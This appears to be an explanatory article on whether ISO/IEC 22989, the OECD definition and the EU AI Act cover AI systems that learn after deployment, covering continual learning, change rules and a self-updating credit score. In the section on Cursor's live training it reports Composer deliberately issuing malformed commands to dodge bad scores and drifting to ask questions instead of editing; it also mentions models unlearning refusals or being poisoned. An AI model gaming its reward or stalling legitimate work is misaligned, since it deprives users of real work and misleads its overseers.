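# Do legal definitions of AI cover systems that learn after deployment?

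## What does it mean for an AI system to learn after deployment, and why do definitions matter?

An AI system learns after deployment when data from its use continue to change how it behaves. Email filters have done this for years, adjusting to the messages people mark as spam. Some coding assistants now do it too. Their maker builds a new version every few hours from users' reactions to the last one.

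Laws and technical standards on artificial intelligence define "AI system" to set what they apply to. The most influential definitions are in ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI vocabulary; the AI Recommendation of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies; and the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. Rules that depend on these definitions often work best for a product that does not change after it is checked. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, observe that much of the governance of AI models to date has focused on the period before release. A system that keeps changing fits this approach poorly, to a degree that depends on what changes and who changes it.

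### Models, weights and systems

Nearly all current AI comes from machine learning. An AI model is a mathematical function that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input (a question, a scan) into an output (an answer, a diagnosis). The developer sets the weights by training the model, which means running examples through it, measuring the error in each output, and moving every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, one step is θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the weights, L for the error and η for the step size. Training a large model takes an enormous number of these steps. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an existing model, using a smaller and usually specialised set of data.

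When training ends, the developer normally freezes the weights. Deployment, when the product goes into use, comes next. Answering questions then uses the frozen weights without changing them, so a chatbot has exactly the same weights after talking to a million people as it had before.

People usually use a model as part of an AI system, which combines one or more models with the software, instructions, data connections, tools and safeguards around them. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and screened 896 academic papers to see how others distinguish models from systems. They found that the distinction was unclear and that there were far more attempts to define systems than models. For today's neural networks, they propose that the model consists of the trained weights and the architecture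 (how the weights connect), while the system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

The distinction between a model and the system built around it can decide who is held responsible for harm. In the Chinese AlienChat case, a court convicted an app's developers of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the system's developers rather than the underlying model, because components of the system had led the model to produce the material. The distinction also matters for change after release, since a system can change a great deal while its model stays fixed.

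### Six ways behaviour can change after release

| What changes | Example | Do the weights change? | Who makes the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights updated in use | An assistant adjusts a user's personal weights after the user corrects an answer | Yes | The running system, by a procedure its provider set up |
| Retraining by the provider | A company trains a new version on last quarter's data and swaps it in | Yes | The provider |
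| Fine-tuning by a third party | A software firm trains a general-purpose model further on legal contracts | Yes | A downstream modifier, meaning a party other than the original provider |
| Memory or retrieved documents | A support agent stores a note about a customer and acts on it a month later | No | Users and the running system, or whoever maintains the documents |
| New prompts, tools or surrounding software | A bank lets its help chatbot make transfers | No | The provider, or the deployer (the organisation using the system) |
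| A changed environment around an unchanged system | A fraud detector meets a scam that criminals invented after its training | No | Nobody in charge of the system |

*Online Learning for LLMs* (2026) gives the personal weights in the first row as an example of an "online learner". This is a model that updates as observations arrive, so one example can affect its prediction on the next. The weights form an adapter, a small add-on to the shared model. Two customers of the same service could therefore be using measurably different models, and nobody would have tested either one in that exact form.

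Researchers usually use "continual learning" to mean changes to a model's weights. Goemans and colleagues define it more loosely, as a model's ability to acquire and exploit knowledge incrementally throughout its lifecycle. They add that this typically requires the weights to evolve, which leaves room for exceptions. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) that learn from feedback in deployment while their weights stay frozen. Users may not notice the difference, since either kind of system may get something right today that it got wrong last week. Whether a statute that mentions "learning" covers both depends on how it is drafted, not on how engineers use the word.

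Tools can affect what an AI system can do as much as training does. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and was the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. Goemans and colleagues use it to argue that testing a model alone can miss what a system built on it can do.

The boundary between weights updated in use and retraining by the provider is less sharp than it appears in the table. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a loop in which the provider deploys a model, collects records of its interactions with users, trains the lessons from them into the weights on its own server, and deploys the updated model. Strictly, each cycle is a separate round of retraining. Everyone would call the result a new version if the cycle ran once a year, but "a system that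 learns in use" seems the better description if it runs every hour, and there is no obvious interval at which one becomes the other.

### Language models that learn from live use

Usama and Qadir (2026) write in *Where Did the Update Go?* that deployed language models are "increasingly trained on their own deployment traffic". Of the three works they cite for this, one describes a commercial product and two present research methods. One of those two, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), opens with the remark that today's AI systems "remain static after deployment". The citations establish that the practice exists at scale in at least one widely used product, but not how common it is.

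That product is Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion to accept or ignore. In September 2025 Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explained in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains Tab by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's actions and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing no suggestion scores 0. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, showing it scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, or p − 0.25. Training on that score therefore pushes the model to show a suggestion only when p exceeds 0.25.

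The method needs fresh data from the current version, because users' reactions to an older version no longer reflect how the new one behaves. Cursor therefore ships a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) to users, gathers their reactions, trains on them, and ships the next checkpoint. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours, and the model handled over 400 million requests a day. The resulting version made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Jackson and colleagues call the approach unusual because most other providers train on static datasets or paid labellers' work and release a named model every few months.

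Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, a model that writes and edits longer stretches of code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company released a new version as often as every five hours, after running each one through its test suites. In a live comparison, the retrained model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

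Live training also taught Composer unwanted behaviours. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued a malformed command, so the model learned to issue malformed commands deliberately on hard tasks to avoid a bad score. Later it drifted towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor's engineers hadn't noticed the drift in their monitoring and changed the scoring. Only people who worked for the provider were in a position to catch it. The stakes are modest in a code editor, but a similar drift in a system that triages patients would be a safety problem.

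The research methods hand more of the process to the model. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model reads a passage, writes notes on it, and is then fine-tuned on those notes. An outer loop of reinforcement learning rewards notes that lead to better answers afterwards. When the model answered questions about the passages without seeing the text, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. People still design the loop, but they no longer choose what each update contains.

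### Why most large models have stood still between releases

A model uses one set of weights for everything it can do, so training that changes them to fit something new can weaken or erase earlier abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and Goemans and colleagues give it as the reason the current generation of language models is largely static.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured the effect by teaching small Qwen3 models twenty invented facts, one after another, including one about a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. After the twentieth, they asked about the first nineteen. The answers were correct 1% of the time when each lesson had repeated a bare statement of the fact, and 46% of the time when each had used 24 varied examples, such as rewordings and applications. In a follow-up experiment,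 whether a fact survived depended on how the researchers taught the later facts, with no clear difference from how they had taught the fact itself. An update can thus damage knowledge unrelated to its subject.

For facts about which the bare-statement models could no longer answer any questions, a median of 69% of the original rise in the statement's probability remained. An inspector therefore could not conclude that a model had lost information just because it could no longer answer a question about it.

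This obstacle, the loss of old skills when a model learns new ones, is weakening. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on three skills in turn (science questions, the use of software tools, and medical reasoning). Under ordinary fine-tuning, performance on each skill dropped once training moved to the next. Their alternative uses two copies of the model, and only the first is given a worked demonstration. The second copy writes its own answers, and training brings its predictions on those answers closer to the first copy's. With this method, the model learned all three skills while retaining the earlier ones. The method uses about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and works poorly on small models, and some forgetting remains. Even so, frozen weights look more like a response to an engineering problem than a permanent feature of the technology, and a law based on the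 assumption that weights stay frozen depends on that problem remaining unsolved.

A model might also forget its training to refuse dangerous requests. Goemans and colleagues warn that a previously safe model could drift into unsafe behaviour in this way, or because malicious users feed it poisoned data.

### Two jobs that legal definitions do

Legal definitions affect systems that learn after deployment in two ways. A scope definition determines whether a law applies at all, and a change rule determines whether an altered system still counts as the one that was approved, or whether it needs a new review or has a new responsible party. In the EU AI Act, the definition of "AI system" is the scope definition, and the term "substantial modification" provides much of the change rule.

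Debate about whether the law "covers" learning systems tends to confuse the scope of a definition with the rules for handling change. Scope is probably easier to get right, because a system that met a definition when it was released will usually still meet it however much it learns. Rules about change have to address how much a system has changed, but some change is the purpose of an update, and much of the rest is hard to see. Usama and Qadir fine-tuned a Qwen model on medical questions and then compared its multiple-choice answers in other fields with those of the original. Accuracy in those fields rose by 1.1 percentage points, but 9.9% of the answers had changed, so a regulator looking only at the average score would have missed nearly all of the change.

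A rule also cannot require identical behaviour. When Usama and Qadir left a model unchanged and only regrouped the requests that the computer processed together, the substance of 11–21% of its open-ended chat responses changed. A rule therefore needs a threshold for how much change is allowed, and it must specify whether a change in the weights, in the behaviour, or in how people use the system triggers the review.

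A law can cover an AI system and still miss changes in its behaviour after deployment if it ties reassessment to the wrong event. Suppose a statute covers any software that infers from data how to rank people, and requires a new assessment whenever the provider retrains the model. A company's CV-ranking tool passes its assessment in January. The tool records which candidates recruiters invite to interview and uses those records to rank later applicants. By December it puts applicants from two or three favoured employers at the top of nearly every list. The statute still covers the tool, which still infers rankings from data, but it doesn't require a new assessment because nobody has retrained the model.

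## How do ISO/IEC 22989 and the OECD define AI, and where does learning come in?

The two main international definitions of AI cover systems whether or not they learn after deployment. ISO/IEC 22989 leaves learning out of its definition and discusses it elsewhere in the same document. The OECD definition mentions it only in a sentence about how AI systems differ from one another.

### The ISO/IEC definition

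The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write technical standards through committees in which national standards bodies take part. ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines an AI system as an "engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" to meet "human-defined objectives". Notes to the definition add that the system can use various techniques to develop a model and that AI systems operate with varying levels of automation. Neither the definition nor the notes mention learning, training or adapting.

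This makes the definition very broad. A payroll program might qualify on a literal reading, because it generates decisions about pay to meet objectives that people defined. A learning requirement would narrow the definition, but it would exclude the wrong systems. Requiring learning in use would exclude most large language models, whose weights stay frozen between releases. Requiring learning during development would exclude expert systems, which apply knowledge supplied by human specialists and which ISO/IEC 22989 counts as AI systems.

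The phrase "human-defined objectives" is the only part of the definition that a system might stop meeting as it learns, because it could learn to pursue something nobody specified. In the extreme case, ISO/IEC call a system autonomous if it can modify "its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. A music service that learns a listener's taste is far from autonomous in this sense, because its goal is still the one the provider set. A system that changed its own goal would probably still meet the definition of an AI system, because people set its original objectives, but the text doesn't settle the point.

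### Continuous learning, retraining and the life cycle

ISO/IEC 22989 has a separate entry for continuous learning, also called continual or lifelong learning. It defines the term as "incremental training of an AI system" that continues "during the operation phase" of the system's life. This definition assumes that the system being trained is already an AI system, so continuous learning is an additional property that an AI system may or may not have.

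In the contents list of the Standards Australia (2023) edition of ISO/IEC 22989, continuous learning falls under the clause on retraining, so the standard treats it as a form of retraining. That fits products such as Cursor's Tab, which either term could describe. The definition of continuous learning requires the training to be incremental and ongoing but sets no minimum frequency.

ISO/IEC 22989 also divides the life of an AI system into stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement. Verification and validation are the checks before release. Continuous validation repeats such checks while the system runs, and re-evaluation is when its owners consider whether it still does what they need. For the CV-ranking tool that came to favour applicants from a few employers, continuous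 validation could mean running the same test applications through it every week and comparing the rankings, and re-evaluation could mean deciding in December whether to keep using it.

A companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), covers how organisations should manage this work, including planned maintenance and retraining to deal with model drift. Model drift is the decline in a model's performance as conditions move away from those it was trained on.

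Learning appears in the standard's vocabulary and life cycle but not in its definition of AI, so a company cannot take its product outside the definition by switching learning on or off. However, if a legislature copied only the definition, its law would cover systems that learn in use without addressing continuous validation. To require continuous validation, the legislature could borrow the standard's wording but would have to write the duty itself.

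### The amendment on generative AI

A draft amendment, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), adds terms for generative AI to the 2022 text. National bodies voted on it between 25 August and 17 November 2025. The catalogue entry for the European version still lists it as unpublished, with a publication date of 17 March 2027.

The amendment does not change the definitions of "AI system" and "continuous learning", and none of its new definitions concerns learning after release, though some help describe how a system can change. It defines an "AI model" as a model used in an AI system, so the standard has separate terms for the trained component and the whole product. It defines a "foundation model" as an AI model that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks.

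The most relevant addition is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. ISO/IEC describe RAG as a way to give a model new or specialised data without fine-tuning or retraining it. The amendment would give regulators a standard term for this arrangement, but not for the change in behaviour when a company replaces the documents.

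A second amendment, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2*, is at a much earlier stage. ISO/IEC registered the project in October 2025, and its entry lists no subject.

### How the OECD rewrote its definition

The OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI in May 2019 and approved a new definition of "AI system" in November 2023. In a post, the OECD says it updated the definition to keep it technically accurate, particularly for generative AI, and to align it with regulatory work under way elsewhere, including in the EU and Japan. Both versions begin with "a machine-based system". The other parts changed as follows.

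| Part | 2019 | November 2023 | The OECD's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Developers program some objectives directly, while others are implicit in rules or come from learning |
| Input | Not mentioned | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Input, including rules and data, plays an important role in how a system operates |
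| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | To make clear that generative AI is included |
| Environment | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Virtual environments are real too |
| Differences between systems | "AI systems are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "Different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems keep evolving after deployment, and the old wording was ambiguous |

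The revision also moved the word "can". The 2019 definition described an AI system as one that "can" make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence an environment. In the new version, the system infers how to generate outputs that "can" influence an environment.

Some of these changes matter little for learning, such as the addition of "content", which matched ISO/IEC's 2022 definition. The change to objectives matters more, because it removed the phrase "human-defined", which ISO/IEC still use. The OECD gives ChatGPT as an example of a system with implicit objectives. Nobody programmed them explicitly; the model acquired them partly by imitating human text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The OECD also had in mind systems that can learn new objectives. Under the 2019 wording, a provider could have argued that an objective its system had picked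 up in use was not "human-defined", but the new wording rules out that argument.

### Why adaptiveness has a sentence of its own

The OECD added "adaptiveness" because some AI systems continue to evolve after their design and deployment. Its examples are recommender systems that adapt to individual preferences and voice recognition systems that adapt to a user's voice. The OECD calls the term "an additional characterisation of an important group of AI systems". Because adaptiveness characterises only one group, it cannot be a test that every AI system has to pass. The definition's first sentence sets the conditions, and its second says that AI systems vary in adaptiveness, so a system at the bottom of that range is still an AI system.

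The OECD changed the verb for a different reason. It was concerned that readers might wrongly take "operate with varying levels" to describe a single system whose autonomy and adaptiveness change over time. The new wording, "different AI systems vary", rules out that reading by comparing one system with another. For example, a voice assistant that adjusts to its owner's accent is more adaptive than a camera that always applies the same weights.

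A single system's adaptiveness can change over time, although the OECD excluded that reading of its definition. For example, a provider can release a coding assistant with fixed weights and start training it on users' reactions a year later. The definition still covers the assistant because it still infers outputs from input. But the wording doesn't identify when the assistant's adaptiveness rose, so a regulator could not use the definition's second sentence as a rule for deciding when a system has changed.

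### The build phase and the use phase

The OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum on 5 March to accompany the new definition. The OECD's *What is AI?*, a post that presents the memorandum's main points, distinguishes between building a system and using it. In the build phase, people supply data, rules or code to produce one or more models. In the use phase, the system passes an input, such as a prompt or a search query, through the models to produce an output.

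Engineers normally use "inference" only for the use phase, but according to the memorandum, the phrase "infer how to generate outputs" also refers to the build phase, in which a model is derived from data. A frozen model therefore satisfies the definition both through the training that produced it and whenever somebody uses it.

The two phases can overlap, because a system can in effect return to the build phase while people are using it. The OECD notes that design and training often continue after release, for example when deployers fine-tune a model or train it continuously, and that this can significantly affect how the system behaves.

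The memorandum also explains the two terms in the definition's second sentence. Adaptiveness is "usually related to" machine-learning systems that can continue to evolve their models after initial development, and training can happen once, periodically or continually. Autonomy is the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement. This is much weaker than autonomy in the ISO/IEC sense, and it means learning can be relevant to both terms. A spam filter that updates itself every night unsupervised would be highly adaptive and highly autonomous. If an engineer had to approve each update, it would be just as adaptive but less autonomous.

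The OECD calls adaptation after deployment "highly significant for the regulation of AI", because it can invalidate assurances about safety and performance that were sound at release. To vouch for a static system, an assessor has to show that its weights at release are acceptable. In an adaptive system, each update produces new weights from the old ones and the latest data, so to vouch for it in advance, the assessor has to show that the weights will be acceptable after any number of updates and for any sequence of data. If each update could use only two possible batches of data, thirty updates would allow 2³⁰ different sequences, or more than a billion.

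The memorandum suggests building automated tests into the adaptation process, so that a system certified as fair at the start does not become biased without anyone noticing. This is manageable because the provider tests only the versions that arise. However, the tests detect only the problems they measure. Cursor's test suites, for example, did not stop Composer from drifting towards asking questions.

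### Four systems under both texts

Both definitions cover all four of the systems below. They differ in how they describe the changes that happen after release.

| System | Output that brings it within both definitions | Continuous learning under ISO/IEC 22989? | Adaptive in the OECD's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier with frozen weights | A prediction of what a picture shows | No | No |
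| Music recommender that adapts to each user | Recommendations | Yes, if use leads to further training | Yes |
| Fraud model that its provider retrains monthly | Predictions | Doubtful | Probably |
| Chatbot with a memory and frozen weights | Content | No | Unclear |

The image classifier is the easiest case. The OECD illustrates inference with a similar system, in which a neural network takes the pixels of an image and outputs a classification. The definition covers the classifier even though it lacks adaptiveness.

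The OECD gives the music recommender as an example of adaptiveness, but whether it learns continuously under ISO/IEC 22989 depends on how it is built. If each listening session adjusts the model's weights, the system is learning continuously. If the service only adds each song to a list that a fixed model reads before making its next suggestion, no training takes place.

Monthly retraining fits the OECD's term "adaptiveness" better than ISO/IEC's "continuous learning". The OECD memorandum mentions periodic training when it explains adaptiveness, whereas continuous learning has to be incremental and ongoing. If a company discards its fraud model every month and trains another from scratch, its training is neither incremental nor ongoing. One could also argue that each month's model is a separate product with no adaptiveness. Neither definition specifies when an updated system stops being the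 same system.

The chatbot is the hardest to classify. Its frozen weights rule out continuous learning, but the draft ISO/IEC amendment would probably make it a RAG system, since it retrieves stored notes about its users to inform its answers. It fits the OECD's 2023 post, which refers to *systems* that continue to evolve, but not the memorandum, which refers to systems that evolve their *models*, though the word "usually" allows for exceptions. The broader reading seems better, because the definition is about systems and the memorandum's concern about outdated assurances also applies to a chatbot with a memory.

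### Legal force

ISO/IEC 22989 is a voluntary standard that defines terms and imposes no duties, so a company that never rechecks a continuously learning product does not breach it. BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), the British edition, describes the standard's more formal status in Europe. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC approved the text without modification in June 2023. Standards bodies in 34 countries then had until December 2023 to make it a national standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. This obligation did not extend to companies that make or use AI, and BSI warns that complying with a British standard does not give immunity from legal obligations.

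The OECD Recommendation is not legally binding either, although governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to follow it. The memorandum is a guide to interpreting the definition. The post explaining the change to "varying levels" has even less authority because it carries a disclaimer that it may not reflect the OECD's official views.

The OECD definition gains legal force when a legislature copies it into a statute, as the EU and several countries have done with versions of the text. The memorandum's warning about assurances does not become law with it, and later OECD revisions do not change the statute. A law that adopted the 2019 wording would therefore still refer to "human-defined objectives" and not mention adaptiveness. The OECD expects legislatures to adjust the text and notes that they may need extra criteria to narrow the definition for a particular context. It deliberately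 left liability out.

Statutes usually define "AI system" in one sentence about a single system, which cannot "vary" in the sense the OECD intended. A drafter who moves adaptiveness into that sentence therefore has to choose another verb, and that verb determines whether learning after deployment becomes a requirement or remains optional.

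## Does the EU AI Act's definition cover systems that learn in use?

The EU AI Act covers AI systems whether or not they learn in use. Its definition of "AI system", in Article 3(1), follows the OECD's 2023 wording closely but describes adaptiveness as something a single system "may" exhibit. A product with frozen weights therefore qualifies as readily as one that updates itself every night. Simple statistical tools are the difficult cases, because official guidance excludes some software that adjusts itself from the definition.

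That guidance is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), document C(2025) 5053 of 29 July 2025. The Commission had released the text in February, and by April it had approved the guidelines but not formally adopted them, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025).

### The seven elements of Article 3(1)

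The European Commission divides the definition into seven elements.

| Wording | What the Commission takes it to mean | Must every AI system have it? |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Hardware and software that compute, including quantum and biological computers | Yes |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | It can produce an output that no person controls or exactly specifies | Yes |
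| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | It can learn by itself while in use | No |
| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that developers encode, or that people can deduce from its behaviour | Yes |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | It relies on AI techniques, such as machine learning or reasoning from encoded knowledge | Yes |
| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Four broad categories of output | Yes |
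| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Its outputs affect objects, data flows or other software | Yes |

The autonomy requirement is easy to meet. A system can qualify even if a person types in every input, provided that the system works out the output. The EU kept the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels" from the OECD's 2019 text, although the OECD dropped it in 2023. The wording makes little difference, since the Commission asks only for some reasonable degree of independence.

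The element on objectives matters more for learning. According to the European Commission, implicit objectives can arise from training data or from a system's interaction with its environment, so a goal a system picks up in use still counts as an objective. The Commission also distinguishes objectives, which are internal to the system, from the intended purpose, which is the use the provider states. The two can differ, as when Cursor's Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, while its intended purpose was still to write code.

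The Act's definition distinguishes AI from other software mainly by inference. Like the OECD, the Commission applies the phrase "infers how to generate outputs" to the building phase, when the system gets its method from training or encoded expert knowledge.

This wording is current. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but its only changes to Article 3 were a rewritten definition of "safety component" and new definitions of two classes of smaller company. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in which Article 3(1) is unchanged. The law firm Osborne Clarke's redline, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also marks no change to Article 3(1).

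### Self-learning and the word "may"

Recital 12 of the EU AI Act, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation but impose no duties, describes adaptiveness as "self-learning capabilities, allowing the system to change while in use". In paragraph 22 of its guidelines, the European Commission restates this as a change in the system's *behaviour* and adds that an adapted system may respond to the same input differently from "the previous system".

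The reference to behaviour helps to classify a chatbot with a memory and frozen weights. Its behaviour changes when it stores a note, so it could count as adaptive even though its model stays the same. "Self-learning" doesn't describe a fraud model well if the provider's engineers retrain it every month, because the model doesn't update itself.

Different results for the same inputs are a sign of adaptiveness but can't serve as a test for it. Usama and Qadir got different chat responses from an unchanged model just by regrouping the requests it processed. The Commission doesn't conclude that a system becomes a new one whenever it adapts, though the phrase "the previous system" might suggest this. The Act deals with that question elsewhere, including in Article 43(4), which covers high-risk systems that continue to learn.

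None of these doubts affects whether the Act applies, because a system doesn't need adaptiveness to be an AI system. In paragraph 23, the European Commission explains that "may" makes adaptiveness "facultative", meaning optional. The law firm Reed Smith likewise writes in *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* that every mandatory element must appear at least once, and that adaptiveness isn't mandatory.

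"At least once" reflects paragraph 10, where the Commission adopts the OECD's two phases, building and use, and accepts that an element of the definition may be present in only one of them. A frozen system can therefore rely on the learning it did while its developer built it. The Commission gives the example of a spam filter that learns from emails labelled by people and then sorts new ones, and the example doesn't require the filter to keep learning.

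A system that keeps learning after deployment stays within the definition for the same reason. The CV-ranking tool that came to favour applicants from a few employers was an AI system in both January and December, because it inferred from data whom to recommend.

Learning can also bring a product into the definition. Suppose a heating controller follows a timetable that engineers wrote, and a later software update lets it learn when people are at home. Before the update, it probably falls outside the Act, because recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". After the update, it infers from data. The European Commission supports this result in paragraph 46, which limits one of its exclusions to software that involves no learning, reasoning or modelling "at any stage of the system lifecycle". On the natural reading, the update makes the controller an AI system,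 though the Commission doesn't discuss such a case.

### Software that the Commission leaves out

Paragraphs 41 to 51 of the guidelines describe software that falls outside the definition. The European Commission bases these exclusions on recital 12, which distinguishes AI from "simpler traditional software systems" and describes inference as going beyond basic data processing.

| Excluded group | One of the Commission's examples | Its reason |
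|---|---|---|
| Systems for improving mathematical optimisation | A learned model of cloud physics that speeds up a weather simulation | The learning improves computation and doesn't go beyond basic data processing |
| Basic data processing | A dashboard that charts sales by region | It presents data without learning, reasoning or modelling |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that searches moves and scores positions by fixed rules | It applies predefined rules and needs no prior learning from data |
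| Simple prediction systems | A forecast that tomorrow's temperature will equal last week's average | A basic statistical rule can achieve the same performance |

Paragraph 41 introduces the list by saying that some systems can infer in a narrow way but may still fall outside the definition because of their "limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output". If "adjust" means changing over time, adaptiveness becomes a requirement again, which contradicts paragraph 23 and would exclude frozen image classifiers and most large language models. The phrase makes more sense if it means varying the output to suit the input, as a frozen network does when it labels one photograph "cat" and the next "dog".

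Paragraph 45 raises the opposite problem, because some systems that do adjust themselves may fall outside the definition. The Commission accepts that optimisation software may include "automatic self-adjustments", but says it may still be excluded if these improve its computational performance. It contrasts them with "adjustments of their decision making models in an intelligent way". One example is a satellite network that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate bandwidth. Such a model could retrain every night and remain excluded. But deciding which region gets bandwidth looks like a decision about the physical world as well as a saving in computation, so the distinction is hard to apply even to the Commission's example.

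Some of the simple prediction systems also change with new data. Suppose a shop forecasts daily sales as the average m of the n days so far. After a day with sales of x, the new average is

m′ = m + (x − m)/(n + 1).

This has the same form as the training step for a neural network, θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ), with error L = ½(m − x)² and step size η = 1/(n + 1). The running average learns from each day's sales in the same mathematical sense as a large model learns from a batch of text, but it has one adjustable number where the large model may have billions. It falls outside the definition because it can do so little, whether or not it learns in use. That is consistent with paragraph 23, but it means somebody has to decide how simple a system must be to be excluded.

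### A credit score that updates every day

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, is close to that line. Suppose a lender uses it to estimate the probability p that an applicant will default:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = −3 + 0.8 × (missed payments) + 1.5 × (share of credit limit in use).

An applicant with one missed payment who is using 40% of their limit has z = −1.6, so p is about 17%. The lender refuses anyone above 20%, so it approves this applicant.

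Each day, for every loan that has just ended, the lender's software adjusts each coefficient by η(y − p)x. Here y is 1 for a default and 0 for full repayment, p is the earlier estimate, and x is the borrower's value for that factor. With η at 0.01, one default by a borrower with the same record raises the coefficient for missed payments from 0.8 to about 0.808. Suppose that after a year this coefficient has reached 1.1 and the others are back at their original values. An identical applicant now has z = −1.3 and p of about 21%, and the lender refuses the loan. This fits paragraph 22's description of adaptiveness, because the same inputs now produce a different result.

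If this score isn't an AI system, the lender does not have the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and the Act's rules on later modifications do not apply. The European Commission notes that the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act, but credit scoring does. According to the law firm William Fry, draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat any system that evaluates a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, whatever else it does, including scoring models for consumer loans and mortgages. Lehtmets (2026) reports in *The Commission just drew the high-risk AI line for insurers* that the Commission published the draft in May 2026 and that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027.

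The case for exclusion starts with paragraph 42, which names logistic regression in a passage about systems outside the definition. The Commission says such methods can infer but don't go beyond basic data processing, and that consolidated use over many years is one indication of this. Lenders have used logistic regression for decades. Paragraph 49 also excludes a system whose performance a basic statistical learning rule can achieve, even if the system technically uses machine learning. The daily updates arguably don't change this, since they only adjust three numbers in a formula whose form stays the same.

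Several early readers interpreted the guidelines this way. When they were released, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (2025) that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression, as somebody had requested. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *What is an AI system?*, lists systems like linear regression among the tools that the Commission "explicitly excludes".

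The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, argued the opposite in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It says paragraph 42 is about systems for improving mathematical optimisation and mentions regression only in that context. The grammar allows this reading, because the excluded systems are those that improve optimisation, or that speed up and approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". On that reading, the Act excludes software that makes a regression run faster but not a regression that ranks borrowers. ICCL also relies on paragraph 45, where the Commission contrasts adjusting a decision-making model with the excluded kind of self-adjustment. A lender that updates its coefficients is adjusting a decision-making model.

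ICCL also criticises the reasoning behind the exclusions. Under recital 12, inference goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling", and ICCL takes any one of the three to be enough. On that reading, the Commission would contradict the Act by saying that some methods infer without going beyond basic data processing. The Commission could answer that the recital describes the capacity of *an AI system* to infer, which leaves room for a weaker kind of inference in other software. That answer doesn't help much with the credit score, which learns its coefficients from labelled examples and applies them to new people. The Commission describes supervised learning, its first example of an AI technique, in almost the same terms.

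ICCL calls the "many years" indicator bizarre and says the length of use should be irrelevant. Under this indicator, a technique new enough to count as AI today could become established and drop out of the definition, even if the systems that use it and the harm they can do stay the same. ICCL also objects to the performance test in paragraph 49. It published these criticisms on 7 February 2025, and the passages it quotes are unchanged in the July version.

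Lawyers have complained more generally about the line the Commission drew. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) finds no obvious logic in the examples and argues that the guidelines magnify contradictions in recital 12 about rules written by people. An article from Conventus Law, *EU*, says the guidelines "muddy the waters further". A lower limit is still useful, because without one a trend line in a spreadsheet could count as an AI system. Data Protection Report expected firms to welcome the suggestion that regression might be out of scope.

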